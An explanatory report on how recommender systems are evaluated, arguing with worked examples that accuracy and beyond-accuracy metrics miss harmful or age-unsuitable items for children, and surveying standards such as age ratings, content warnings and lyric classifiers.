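# Evaluating what recommender systems show: harmful and unsuitable items, including for children

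## What recommender systems do and how they are usually judged

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, films, books or songs, for a user. Streaming services use recommender systems to fill their home pages, shops use them to suggest a next purchase, and social networks use them to decide which posts a person sees first. These services offer far more items than anyone could browse, so users mostly see the N highest-ranked items, which researchers call the recommendation list or top-N list.

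Researchers usually judge a recommender system by an accuracy metric, a score for how well its recommendations match the items the user chose. A good score is evidence that the system has captured the user's habits, but separate evidence is needed to show that the items are suitable for that user.

### From catalogue to list

Suppose a 14-year-old finishes a superhero film on a general-audience streaming service. The service has a catalogue of items and a log of what users have done with them. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, write each log entry as a triple (u, i, τ), where u is the user, i is the item and τ is whatever else the service recorded, such as the time and the kind of action. Some entries are explicit feedback, such as a four-star rating or a like. Implicit feedback is more plentiful and consists of actions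 from which the system infers that the user liked the item, such as clicking on it, buying it or, here, watching a film to the end. Missing entries are harder to interpret. If the teenager has never opened a certain documentary, they may dislike it or may never have come across it.

The system uses the log to compute a user model, which is an estimate of the person's tastes. For the 14-year-old, this might be little more than a list of numbers computed from the films watched so far. Rampisela (2026) points out in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that a system may add attributes of the user or the context, such as time and location. Many systems don't use these attributes, so their user models don't include age.

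Scoring a whole catalogue at every visit would be slow, so large services first retrieve a smaller set of candidates and rank only those. The social network X, for example, has published the code behind its For You feed. According to the accompanying description (X, 2026), candidates come mainly from recent posts by accounts the user follows and posts by strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. To find the strangers' posts, one part of the system turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system picks the posts whose numbers best fit the user's.

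A round of filters then drops duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors. (One of these filters bears the name AgeFilter. It concerns the age of the post.) A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, estimates for each remaining post the probability of 15 reactions, among them a like, a reply, a click, a block and a report. The post's score is a weighted sum of these:

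score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + w₁₅ × P(report)

The system scores each post by the reactions it is predicted to get, with positive weights for likes and shares and negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. After some adjustments, for instance to limit the number of posts by one author, it sorts the posts by score and keeps the top K. A final filter then removes spam and posts that contain violence or gore.

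### The algorithms that experiments compare

Academic experiments are usually simpler and compare a handful of published algorithms. Most of these use collaborative filtering, which relies on records of who chose what and assumes that people with similar histories will like similar things. Content-based methods instead use attributes of the items, such as genre or director. *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, 2022) describes the most common families of algorithms.

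- Most-popular methods recommend to everyone the items with the most recorded interactions.
- Neighbourhood methods look for users with similar histories (UserKNN) or for items that the same people tend to choose (ItemKNN), and recommend what those neighbours suggest.
- Matrix factorisation methods fit a short list of numbers to each user and each item, and predict the user's interest in an item from the product of the two lists.
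- Graph methods, such as RP³β, treat users and items as points, draw a line wherever a user chose an item, and favour items that a short random walk from the user is likely to reach.
- Autoencoders, such as MultiVAE, compress a user's whole history and reconstruct it, and recommend items that score highly in the reconstruction although the user never chose them.

Two further methods, SLIM and EASEᴿ, are hard to classify in this scheme. Both compute an item's score as a weighted sum over the items already in the user's history, and Anelli and colleagues put them in a separate family, linear models. *When Preference Is Not Enough* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2026), which reports a later experiment on children, groups SLIM with matrix factorisation and EASEᴿ with the autoencoders. In their basic form, all these methods take the log as input and use no information about what the items depict.

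Several of the algorithms are old, but experiments on them are still informative for the datasets that researchers commonly use. Anelli and colleagues tuned ten algorithms with equal care and ran them on three such datasets. No algorithm was best throughout, and neither of the two neural models came first on any accuracy measure. The datasets were fairly small, however, and they warn that larger ones might give a different ranking. A result for UserKNN on a few thousand film fans is therefore good evidence about collaborative filtering at that scale, but much weaker evidence about a feed like X's.

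### The hidden-history test

There are three ways to evaluate a recommender. In an online test, a company shows different versions to different groups of its live users and compares their behaviour. In a user study, researchers recruit participants and ask what they think of the recommendations. In an offline test, researchers run algorithms on recorded data, without live users. Mancino and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Zangerle and Bauer in which more than 70% of published studies relied on offline tests. Researchers use them because they are cheap, other researchers can repeat them, and they require no access to a platform. When the users are children, there is also an ethical reason to test offline, because no child has to see a dubious recommendation for the experiment.

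The standard offline test hides part of each user's history. The researcher trains the algorithm on the rest, has it recommend items missing from that remaining history, and counts how many of the hidden items appear in the list. The experiment by Ungruh and colleagues followed the usual steps. One of their two datasets was MovieLens-1M, a long-established collection of film ratings. They treated ratings above 3 out of 5 as likes and dropped users with fewer than five of them, which left 6,034 users and 575,272 interactions. They then randomly split each user's interactions into 70% for training, 20% for choosing each algorithm's settings (the validation set), and 10% for testing. After choosing the settings, they retrained each algorithm on the training and validation sets combined and generated 25 recommendations per user.

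A researcher can choose which part of the history to hide at random, or hide the most recent interactions. Mancino and colleagues reviewed 517 papers, covering 1,497 pairings of a paper with a dataset, and found random splits in 57% of the pairings and time-based splits in about 27%. A random split can put a film that someone watched in June into the training data and one from March into the test, so the algorithm has information that no live system would have had in March. This measures how well the algorithm fills gaps in a known taste, while a time-based split comes closer to measuring how well it predicts what the person will choose next. For this reason, Mancino and colleagues treat any reported score as a result of both the algorithm and the test procedure.

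The test also usually counts any item missing from the user's log as a wrong answer, even if the user would have loved it. Rampisela notes that this makes scores too low, so a low score does not by itself prove that a recommender is poor.

### Precision, recall and nDCG

Researchers mostly use three accuracy metrics. They calculate each one on the first k items of a user's list, hence the notation "@k", and usually report the average across all users. Precision is the share of those k items that are hidden items, and recall is the share of the user's hidden items that appear among those k.

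precision@k = (hidden items in the top k) / k

recall@k = (hidden items in the top k) / (all hidden items)

Neither formula takes account of order within the top k. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, does. It gives each correct item a credit that shrinks with its position, adds up the credits, and divides by the total for an ideal list with all the correct items at the top:

DCG@k = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), summed over positions i = 1 to k

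nDCG@k = DCG@k / IDCG@k

Here relᵢ is 1 if the item at position i is one of the hidden items and 0 otherwise, and IDCG@k is the DCG of the ideal list. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the test hides four of the 14-year-old's films and the algorithm returns a list of five, with hidden films in positions 1 and 4. Precision@5 is 2/5, or 0.40, and recall@5 is 2/4, or 0.50. For nDCG, the film in position 1 adds 1/log₂(2) = 1 and the film in position 4 adds 1/log₂(5) ≈ 0.43, so DCG is 1.43. An ideal list would have hidden films in positions 1 to 4 and a DCG of 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43 = 2.56, so nDCG is 1.43 / 2.56, or about 0.56. If the two films were in positions 4 and 5, precision and recall would be the same but nDCG would fall to 0.32. The other three films on the list count as misses, and the scores are the same whether they are cartoons or slasher films.

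*Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) compared several software libraries and found that they all gave the same values for precision and recall but different values for nDCG. The nDCG values can differ, for example, when a user has fewer hidden items than the list has places, as in the case above. *Evaluating the performance-deviation of itemKNN in RecBole and LensKit* (2024) traced differing scores from two widely used libraries to how they handle the ideal list in that situation. If the ideal list had five correct films instead of the four that exist, the teenager's score would drop from 0.56 to 0.49 with no change in the recommendations. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies use the same code.

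### Measures beyond accuracy

Researchers have long accepted that a list can be accurate and still be poor, for example if it offers ten near-identical films. They have a set of "beyond accuracy" measures for this:

- Diversity is how much the items in a list differ from one another.
- Novelty is how far the list departs from what the user probably knows already, which researchers often estimate from how unpopular the items are.
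- Calibration is how closely the mix of categories in the list matches the mix in the user's history, so that someone who watches 70% comedies and 30% thrillers gets roughly that split.
- Fairness has two main senses: that different users or groups of users get equally good recommendations, or that items and their makers get a fair share of exposure, meaning the occasions on which the system shows an item to a user.

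As researchers usually define them, none of these measures whether an item is violent or meant for adults. They also haven't replaced accuracy. The survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) covers work that focuses on a quality other than accuracy, yet every offline study in it still reports at least one accuracy metric, most often nDCG, precision or recall.

Companies with live users have other measures, but these have a similar bias. *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, published by Bauer, Said and Zangerle, contains the proceedings of a May 2024 seminar on the subject, attended by 41 researchers and practitioners. Bart Goethals, who works at the University of Antwerp and in industry, observed that online tests commonly use measures such as the click-through rate, which is the share of displayed items that people click. He said these measures often capture only short-term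 behaviour. Jürgen Ziegler of the University of Duisburg-Essen added that accuracy scores may correlate only weakly with how good people find their recommendations. The organisers considered current evaluation practice too narrow.

### Harmful items, unsuitable items and young users

An evaluation of the items themselves has to separate harmful items from unsuitable ones. A harmful item is likely to injure or distress many of the people who see it, or it breaks a law or a platform's rules. An unsuitable item may be acceptable in general but is wrong for a given audience or person. A video that coaches viewers in starving themselves is harmful whoever is watching. A film rated R, the American label that Ungruh and colleagues read as "17 and over", may be a fine recommendation for an adult but unsuitable for a 14-year-old. A service can search for harmful items by looking at its catalogue alone,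 but to find unsuitable ones it also has to consider the viewer.

In *Are Recommender Systems Serving Children?* (2025), Robin Ungruh, a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology, judges recommendations to children by whether they match the child's preferences and whether they avoid harm. Ungruh calls the first criterion the "classical" perspective, since it applies the ordinary idea of relevance to a group that evaluations tend to overlook. The second is non-maleficence, the principle of doing no harm, which for Ungruh includes keeping children away from inappropriate content and not reinforcing stereotypes. An item can meet one criterion and fail the other. A 12-year-old may want to watch a horror film that could harm them and have no interest in a harmless film about ponies. Ungruh cites a 2016 paper by Tang and Winoto whose title, "I should not recommend it to you even if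 you will like it", describes the case of the horror film.

Ungruh focuses on services built for a general audience rather than children's apps, because children spend much of their time on those services. As Ungruh and Pera (2024) observe in *Ah, that's the great puzzle*, engineers designed most of the recommenders children meet there with adults in mind. Ungruh proposes a "child-aware" recommender, which treats children as part of a mixed user base and remains useful to the adults in it.

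Children account for a small share of the interactions in some public datasets. *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2025) reports shares of 2.83% for films, 2.88% for books and 10.80% for music, where the cutoff was 17 instead of 18. Users reported their own ages, so a child who entered a false birth year counts as an adult, and the film ratings date from the early 2000s. The figures therefore can't tell us how many children use a video platform today, but they do show that an average accuracy score on these datasets mostly reflects the choices of users recorded as adults.

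A researcher can use the hidden-history test on such data to address Ungruh's first question, provided the scores are reported separately for each age group. The second question requires a judgement about each item and the age at which it becomes acceptable, which a log of clicks and ratings does not contain.

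## Why accuracy metrics and user models miss unsuitable items

A program can compute precision, recall and nDCG from catalogue numbers alone, with no record of what the numbers stand for. This lets researchers use the same metrics for films, songs and shoes, but it also means an algorithm can fill a child's list with films for adults without lowering its score.

### Two lists with the same score

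Suppose the test hides one film from the 14-year-old's history, an adventure rated PG-13. Two algorithms each return ten films and put the adventure second. The other nine films on list A carry ratings of PG or PG-13, while the other nine on list B all carry an R. With a single hidden film, the ideal list has that film at the top, so the calculation for both lists is:

DCG@10 = 1 / log₂(2 + 1) = 0.631

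IDCG@10 = 1 / log₂(1 + 1) = 1

nDCG@10 = 0.631 / 1 = 0.631

| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| Precision@10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Recall@10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Films unsuitable for a 14-year-old | 0 | 9 |

The other nine films count as misses on both lists. If the adventure were first on list B, that list's nDCG would rise to 1, and a researcher relying on the scores would wrongly prefer it to list A.

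List B is an extreme case, but milder ones are easy to find. In the MovieLens catalogue that Ungruh and colleagues used for their experiment on films and anime, 43% of the films were rated R, so a random selection of ten films would include about four R-rated ones.

### When the hidden film is itself unsuitable

The hidden-history test counts whatever the user chose as a correct answer. In that dataset, more than a third of the films that under-18s had liked were rated R or adults-only. A random split puts roughly the same share among the hidden films, so an algorithm scores higher when it recommends them.

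Suppose the test hides four of the 14-year-old's films, two rated PG-13 and two rated R. One system returns a list of five with all four at the top and scores an nDCG of 1. Another system works in the same way but withholds R-rated films from anyone under 17. It puts the two PG-13 films first and fills the remaining places with other suitable films. The safeguard lowers its score by more than a third, to 1.63 / 2.56, or 0.64.

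Accuracy metrics affect which algorithms researchers build as well as how they grade them. Ungruh and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings by nDCG@10 on the validation set, which is ordinary practice. A setting that kept R-rated films away from children would tend to score lower than one that did not, so it would be less likely to be chosen.

### What a better user model learns

If the 14-year-old has watched a lot of R-rated horror, a crude user model might miss this and recommend whatever is popular. A better model will detect the pattern and recommend more films like those, which earns it a higher accuracy score but may well make its list less suitable. If the teenager then watches one of the recommended films, that viewing is logged and strengthens the model's estimate that they like R-rated horror.

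Adding the user's age to the model doesn't necessarily help. An algorithm trained for accuracy would use the age to predict what 14-year-olds tend to choose, and some of what they choose is R-rated. The algorithm would need a label or a rule to identify films that are unsuitable for that age.

Personalised recommendations do not always reproduce what is in a user's history. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) matches nearly 23 million MovieLens ratings with content warnings, which are labels naming sensitive material. The warnings come from Does the Dog Die?, a website where visitors vote on whether a film contains, for example, gore or the death of an animal. A second dataset covers 306,111 stories from the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, with their warning tags and the readers who liked them.

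Kovacs and colleagues trained a matrix factorisation method on each dataset and generated 100 recommendations for each of 1,000 users. They then compared the share of items with a given warning in the recommendations with the share in the items the user had liked. In both datasets, the personalised method recommended a smaller share of items with warnings than the users' histories contained. Its share was also smaller than that from recommending popular items or picking at random.

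This is good evidence that personalisation does not always increase exposure to sensitive material, but weaker evidence about accurate personalisation, because neither method predicted people's choices well. Only about 0.2% of the top-ten film recommendations were hidden items, and about 0.04% for fan fiction. In the experiment on films and anime, by contrast, algorithms tuned for accuracy tended to recommend a higher share of R-rated items than the users' histories contained.

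In the data from Kovacs and colleagues, sensitive items were not consistently more or less popular than others, so people's tastes cannot be relied on to keep them out of the recommendations. Stories tagged as pornography had about 35 more public likes than other stories, in a collection where the average was 150, while stories tagged with death had about 40 fewer. Films with gore had slightly lower ratings, and films in which someone abuses alcohol had slightly higher ones. An algorithm that follows popularity would therefore rank some kinds of sensitive item higher and others lower, and a researcher could not tell which from its accuracy score.

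### Diversity, calibration and fairness

The usual measures beyond accuracy, such as diversity and novelty, also miss unsuitable items. List B could contain a war film, an erotic thriller, a slasher film and a crime drama, and still score well on diversity. Its novelty score would rise if the slasher film were obscure.

Calibration does use a property of the items, most often genre. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children*, measured calibration by genre with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard distance between two distributions. With P(g) as the share of genre g in the history, Q(g) as its share in the recommendations and M(g) as the average of the two, it is:

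JSD = ½ Σ P(g) log₂[P(g) / M(g)] + ½ Σ Q(g) log₂[Q(g) / M(g)]

If the teenager's history is half comedy and half horror, a list with the same split gets a JSD of 0, which is a perfect score. The score is the same whether the horror films are spooky family films or full of torture. A researcher could include information about suitability by replacing the genres with audience labels such as PG-13 and R. But a list would then score best when its share of R-rated films matched the share in the teenager's history, while a parent or regulator would probably want the list to contain none.

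Most fairness measures have a similar limitation. Kovacs and colleagues note that many of them capture discrepancies between users' expressed preferences and the items they receive. A system that predicts the choices of children and adults equally well would pass such a test even if both groups received lists full of R-rated films. Measures of fairness towards the makers of items don't help either, since makers of adult films are entitled to their share of exposure. One exception is a study in Ungruh's doctoral project that examined stereotypes in films and books that recommenders might show to children, but it had to analyse the items themselves.

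### Watch time and reports on Kuaishou

A recommender that learns from behaviour may not learn to avoid harmful items, even if people leave them quickly or complain about them. Early recommenders often optimised for clicks, which favoured items with attention-grabbing titles. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) describe in *What are you optimizing for?* how companies including Yahoo and Facebook turned to dwell time, the time a person spends on a page before returning to the recommendations. Hand-designed metrics could not capture even the fairly simple concept of clickbait, so most large systems eventually trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled. Stray and colleagues consider hateful posts, sexual content and posts that advocate violence too complex for simple behavioural metrics.

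De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) examined the question directly in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, using KuaiRand, a public dataset from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, which has over 300 million daily users. KuaiRand covers one month in the spring of 2022 and records how long people watched each video and whether they pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report". De Toni and colleagues count either one as a report. Only about 29% of the sampled users reported anything. The analysis covers 7,601 users who did, with 56 million viewings in total.

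Even among these users, about 60% reported fewer than one in every thousand videos they saw, and 96% reported fewer than one in a hundred. The median user saw 4,623 videos in the month, so one report per thousand videos would amount to four or five reports. De Toni and colleagues suggest that users report so little because the buttons take several taps to reach and many people skip what they dislike.

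De Toni and colleagues found that watch time did little to distinguish reported videos from unreported ones. The proportion of each video that people watched had a similarly shaped distribution in both groups, with a high peak near zero, where people had skipped the video almost at once, and a smaller one near its full length. The researchers conclude that maximising engagement does not imply showing people less harmful videos.

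The dataset also includes cases in which a user saw the same video twice. When users reported a video only on the second viewing, they watched it for an average of 10.7 seconds that time, compared with 10.5 seconds when they reported it on neither viewing. About 8% of the users saw a video again after reporting it.

De Toni and colleagues nevertheless think that very short viewing can serve as an early indicator of undesired content, and the repeat viewings offer some support. Users had watched videos they later reported for only 0.5 seconds the first time, compared with 2.7 seconds for videos they never reported. But skipping is common. In 21% of all viewings, people watched none of the video. Even if 1% of viewings led to a report, a higher rate than nearly all of these users reached, and every reported video was among those skipped, about 95% of the skipped videos would still be unreported.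 Some of those were no doubt unwelcome too, but the log doesn't show whether a skipped video bored or upset someone.

The study is limited as evidence about harm because people press "Do not recommend" for many reasons, and De Toni and colleagues stress that an unwanted item is different from a harmful one. Partly for this reason, they based their own method for limiting unwanted videos on explicit reports rather than low ratings or skips. The analysis also doesn't separate users by age, and the engagement argument is weakest for children. A 14-year-old fascinated by a violent clip will watch it to the end and report nothing. X's formula subtracts points when a report is likely, but the predicted probability of a report from this viewer would be close to zero.

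### How well algorithms match children's tastes

Researchers have looked more closely at whether recommenders serve children's preferences. They mainly worried that recommenders would favor adults' tastes over children's, because adults supply most of the data. In the study that introduced the genre measure, Ungruh and colleagues tested this with listening records from the music service Last.fm. They trained algorithms on data from June to August 2013, chose the settings using September's data, and tested the predictions on October's. The 18,065 users fell into three groups: children aged 12 to 16, "mainstream" users aged 17 to 29, and older adults.

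With iALS, a matrix factorisation method, children received more accurate recommendations than either adult group. Ungruh and colleagues attribute this to algorithms' tendency to recommend popular songs, which the youngest listeners tend to like.

Ungruh and colleagues then repeated the experiment on films, books and a second set of Last.fm records, and the results were less consistent. The table gives the average nDCG for iALS, but the datasets differ too much to compare rows.

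| Dataset | Children | Mainstream users | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music, first study | 0.027 | 0.019 | Yes |
| Music, second study | 0.038 | 0.030 | Yes |
| Films | 0.292 | 0.322 | Yes |
| Books | 0.106 | 0.080 | No |

Popularity again seems to explain much of the pattern, since children in the film and book data preferred popular titles less than mainstream users did. The books recommended to children also matched their usual genres less closely than the books recommended to adults matched theirs.

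Both studies also tried training the algorithms on children's data alone. For films, this made iALS worse at predicting children's choices, lowering children's average nDCG from 0.292 to 0.197. The cause may be that children's tastes are hard to predict without extra data, or that 218 children provide far less data than 5,949 users of all ages. Either way, the most accurate recommendations for children came from a model trained mostly on what adults had watched.

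These findings show whether children get what they like, but not whether it is suitable, because the hidden items are the children's own choices. Algorithms matched children's tastes best in music, yet *Blurred Lines* (Heijne, Ungruh and Pera, 2026) analysed the lyrics of about 30,000 songs and found that inappropriate lyrics were common in music that children often hear. An algorithm that perfectly predicts what a child listens to will therefore recommend those songs too.

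The experiment on films and anime is the clearest example because it measured both accuracy and age ratings for the same recommendations. Children were not an underserved group by nDCG, and on the anime data, users aged 15 to 17 had the highest scores. Yet roughly a third to a half of the items the algorithms recommended to children were rated R or above.

### The case for measuring only preference

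Researchers have good reasons to rely on preference metrics. An adult who enjoys violent thrillers can fairly complain about a service that hides them, and the omission will show up in a metric based on that person's own choices. Kovacs and colleagues, who built their datasets to study sensitive material, argue that services should let users choose to avoid it rather than ban it outright.

Preference metrics also take little extra work because a service already has its log, whereas somebody has to produce information about content. On Does the Dog Die?, Kovacs and colleagues found only 52% of the films in their MovieLens data, and those films often lacked votes on particular warnings.

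Finally, a preference metric relies on users' logged choices, so the researcher does not have to decide what is harmful. Stray and colleagues point out that the definitions of categories such as hateful posts and misinformation are politically contested, and that classifiers for toxic language can misclassify posts in ways biased by race and gender. They add that system designers mostly deal with the problems they can see, which gives extra weight to their own moral views.

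A service that showed a 14-year-old only nursery cartoons would pass any test for violent or sexual content. An accuracy metric would be needed to show how badly it served them.

But leaving content out of an evaluation is also a judgement about content. Suppose a researcher scores each list as follows, where λ is the weight given to unsuitable items:

overall score = nDCG − λ × (share of unsuitable items)

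Reporting nDCG alone amounts to setting λ to zero. List A from the first example scores 0.631 and list B scores 0.631 − 0.9λ, so anyone who gives unsuitable items any weight will prefer list A, without having to settle how bad the nine films are. For the system that withholds R-rated films, the unfiltered list scores 1 − 0.4λ if its fifth film is suitable, and the filtered list scores 0.64, so the filtered list scores higher only if λ is above about 0.9. Reasonable people could disagree about whether λ should be that high, so the objection that content judgements are contested is a serious one in this case.

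The argument from choice is also weaker than it looks, because a log records what people did, which may differ from what they would endorse on reflection. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that many people watch more television than they approve of afterwards.

### Items that a service should not recommend even if the user would like them

Tang and Winoto (2016), in *I should not recommend it to you*, challenge preference as the standard more directly. They argue that whether a person will like an item and whether a system should recommend it are separate questions, and that users see the difference. In their experiment, 111 participants judged how appropriate films, books and games with various kinds of potentially harmful content would be as recommendations for teenagers and for adult couples. The participants' answers showed that they took ethical considerations into account. Tang and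 Winoto believe that such judgements could predict how much people trust a recommender.

This evidence comes from a small pilot study of what people find appropriate, and it cannot show that any of the items would injure a teenager. The argument may not need proof of injury, however. *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, by Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, observes that exposing someone to a risk can wrong them even if no harm follows. For example, a doctor who treats a patient negligently has done wrong even if the patient recovers. The paper includes exposure to potentially damaging content among the risks that a recommender may impose. On this view, a service can be at fault for recommending a brutal horror film to a 12-year-old, even if the child enjoys it and sleeps soundly afterwards and the recommender scores highly on accuracy.

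Tang and Winoto propose a recommender with two layers, in which an ordinary system produces recommendations and a filter that users can adjust screens out items they consider morally inappropriate. Milano and colleagues object that such designs shift responsibility from the service to its users, who may lack the time or skill to protect themselves. The filter settings can also reveal private information, since a person may block a topic because they find it distressing.

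Children pose a further problem, because the child who wants to see the film may also be the one adjusting the filter. A parent, the service or a regulator then has to set the standard, and they can't simply appeal to what everyone thinks. In Tang and Winoto's experiment, gender played a key role in participants' moral judgements, especially about whether an item was appropriate.

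## Deciding which items are harmful or unsuitable, and for whom

A content audit, which inspects the recommended items themselves, needs a written standard for which items count as harmful or unsuitable. Suppose two researchers inspect the same ten films recommended to the 14-year-old. One counts the R-rated films and finds three, while the other counts the films that show blood and finds six, including some PG-13 adventures. Both counts are correct, but readers can't interpret them without knowing the rules each researcher used.

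### Three kinds of judgement

The items that an audit might count fall into three groups, which differ in how much the auditor has to know about the viewer.

| Judgement | Example | What the auditor has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful to almost anyone | A video that coaches viewers in starving themselves | The item |
| Unsuitable below an age | A brutal horror film | The item and the viewer's age |
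| Unsuitable for one person | A fertility advert shown to someone who is infertile | The item, the person and often the moment |

Kovacs and colleagues cite reports that YouTube repeatedly showed fertility-related adverts to infertile women who had tried to opt out. The adverts were presumably legal and suitable for all ages, so an audit based on laws or age ratings would have missed them.

An audit should report the three groups separately. If 10% of a teenager's recommendations are "unsuitable", they could be films that a cautious parent would postpone for two years or videos that encourage self-harm. (Research on short videos draws a further distinction between explicit, implicit and unintended harm.)

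### Laws and platform rules

Laws and platform rules are most useful for items that are harmful to almost anyone. Legislators and courts decide what is illegal, and a company's staff decide what else its service will not carry or recommend. An auditor who adopts these rules can hold the company to a standard it already has to meet or has set for itself.

However, much of what is unsuitable for a child is legal and within the rules. Laws that protect children don't always help, because some deal with other matters. *Evaluating recommender systems with and for children* (Gómez, Charisi and Chaudron, 2021) discusses two laws that protect children's personal data, the American Children's Online Privacy Protection Act and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. These laws affect what a streaming service may record about a child, but they don't settle which films it may recommend.

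Platform rules can also be too narrow. TikTok blocked search results for #skinnytok after people came to associate it with unhealthy weight loss, and redirected those searches to an eating-disorder organisation. An auditor can easily check whether the block works, but The Public's Radio's *TikTok bans skinnytok but content promoting unhealthy eating persists* reports that similar content remained on the platform. A video can promote the same behaviour without the hashtag, and a feed can recommend it to someone who never searched for it.

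### Age ratings

Professional raters assign most film ratings. Ungruh and Pera explain that Netflix and Disney+ use ratings from human assessors, who either follow the platform's own guidelines or work for outside bodies such as the Motion Picture Association, the American industry group that issues ratings such as PG-13 and R. The association's criteria include violence, profanity, nudity, sex, drug use and the film's theme. Age ratings are convenient for an audit because they cover many films and someone other than the auditor has assigned them.

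Age ratings are coarse. A film can get an R for swearing or for scenes of torture, and an audit that counts R ratings treats the two alike. An R rating also doesn't mean that no 14-year-old should see the film, since American cinemas admit under-17s accompanied by a parent or guardian. Ungruh and Pera add that researchers dispute how well ratings measure actual harm. Ratings concentrate on explicit material and can miss stereotypes and misinformation, and they account for a child's age but not for other differences between children.

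*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (2026) contrasts the graded ratings for films with the American music industry's "Parental Advisory" label, which is voluntary and has no levels. A mildly suggestive song and a graphic one can therefore both carry the label or both go without it. According to *Detecting explicit content in songs*, the French streaming service Deezer's account of its own research, someone at the record company typically decides whether a song gets the label, following that company's internal guidelines.

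A missing tag is even harder to interpret. A Deezer researcher quoted by The Next Web (2020) said it could mean that a song was suitable for everyone or that nobody at the record label had made a decision. The researcher also said that a large part of Deezer's catalogue had no tag. An auditor who treats every untagged song as clean will therefore undercount explicit songs.

Ratings can be more detailed. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families, had experts grade music from 0 to 5 on several aspects of its content. *Positive and Risky Message Assessment for Music Products* (2023) used these grades to build a dataset of 1,119 albums and singles, containing 10,661 songs. That is a small part of any streaming catalogue, and the music is all in English and mostly Western. By the time the paper was submitted, the music reviews were no longer on the organisation's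 website.

### Community warnings and research categories

Content warnings come from audiences or creators rather than officials. Kovacs and colleagues matched MovieLens with Does the Dog Die?, a site where visitors vote on 137 possible warnings for each film. They treated a warning as present if at least 75% of the votes were "yes" and as absent if at least 75% were "no". Such warnings can cover things that no ratings board would restrict a film for, such as a hospital scene or the death of a parent. The warnings don't specify a minimum age, so an auditor still has to decide which ones matter for a 14-year-old.

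Their main weakness is missing votes. The dataset has nearly 4.5 million combinations of a film and a warning, and about 79% of them have no votes. The warning clearly applies in 3.5% of all combinations and in 16% of those with votes. The 3.5% figure is calculated as if every combination without votes were free of the problem. The 16% figure is probably too high for films in general, because people are more likely to vote on a warning when they have noticed the problem.

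Researchers also define their own categories, often to capture what ratings leave out. Stereotypes are an important example for children, and they can appear in a film without any violence or swearing. Ungruh and Pera argue that children may take what they see in the media as an accurate picture of the world, so stereotyped characters could shape their beliefs about gender or social groups.

In *Tuning Into Bias*, Chen, Satish and colleagues looked for gender bias in 537,553 English-language songs. They used a program to group the lyrics by topic and found a shift over time from romance towards the sexualisation of women. This is useful evidence about songs in general, but an audit would also need a rule for when an individual song is too stereotyped to recommend to a child. Researchers have to write that rule themselves, and others may reasonably reject it.

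### Four ways to judge a song

Research on song lyrics at Delft University of Technology shows how much the choice of standard matters. Heijne and colleagues examined the lyrics of about 30,000 songs from several perspectives and found that inappropriate lyrics were common. For an earlier bachelor's thesis, *Recommending Appropriate Lyrics to Youngsters*, Heijne (2024) ran four programs on 37,993 songs from Genius, a website where users post lyrics. One program checked each song against a list of curse words banned by Google. The other three estimated the probability that the lyrics were profane, offensive or hateful. Heijne defined offensive speech as rude or insulting language and hate speech as language that targets groups such as religious minorities or women.

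| Genre | Songs | Songs with a listed curse word | Median probability: profane | Median probability: offensive | Median probability: hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rap | 30,050 | 88% | 0.996 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| R&B | 4,537 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Pop | 5,223 | 35% | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Rock | 3,320 | 27% | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Country | 164 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Some songs belong to more than one genre, but rap songs with a listed curse word alone make up about 70% of the collection, so most of the songs are inappropriate by that standard. The standard is strict, because a song with one listed word counts the same as a song with fifty. The collection is also about four-fifths rap, which reflects the website's focus rather than what children hear.

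The ranking changes with the standard too. Rock has one of the lowest scores for profanity but the highest for hate speech. Heijne concludes that rock is likely to contain hate speech, but the numbers support this only weakly. The median probability was 0.46, so the program rated at least half of the rock songs as more likely to be free of hate speech than to contain it. The results do show that a single yes-or-no label would hide differences between kinds of inappropriate lyrics.

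Heijne also used three readability formulas to estimate whether children could understand the songs. The average song was understandable to children aged 5 to 8 according to one formula, while the average rap song was at the level of ages 13 to 14 according to another. Rap was the hardest genre to understand on all three, so the youngest listeners may not understand some of its worst lines. But the formulas rely on features such as sentence length and familiar words, and children can repeat words they don't understand.

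Heijne recommends filtering songs for children, but not by genre or by the explicit label alone. Removing all rap and R&B would discard more than 3,600 rap songs without a listed curse word and leave at least 500 rock songs with one. Heijne instead proposes checking each song for several kinds of inappropriate content. That filter would still catch only what its standard covers, and the four programs did not check specifically for sexual content, misogyny, violence or drug use. A count of songs in a catalogue also can't show which ones a recommender suggests to children, and Heijne and colleagues call for further research on recommenders.

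### Recovery from an eating disorder

An item that would pass every standard described so far can still be dangerous for some people. *Recommender System-Induced Eating Disorder Relapse* (Golbeck, 2025) considers people recovering from an eating disorder, for whom recommendations may contribute to a relapse. One difficulty is that a recommender may link recovery content with content that promotes the disorder.

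Collaborative filtering could link eating disorder recovery videos to videos that promote extreme thinness if many of the same people have watched both, even without any information about what the videos show. A content-based method could make the same mistake, because both kinds of video may discuss food, weight and bodies. A person looking for help would then get recommendations for the material they are trying to avoid.

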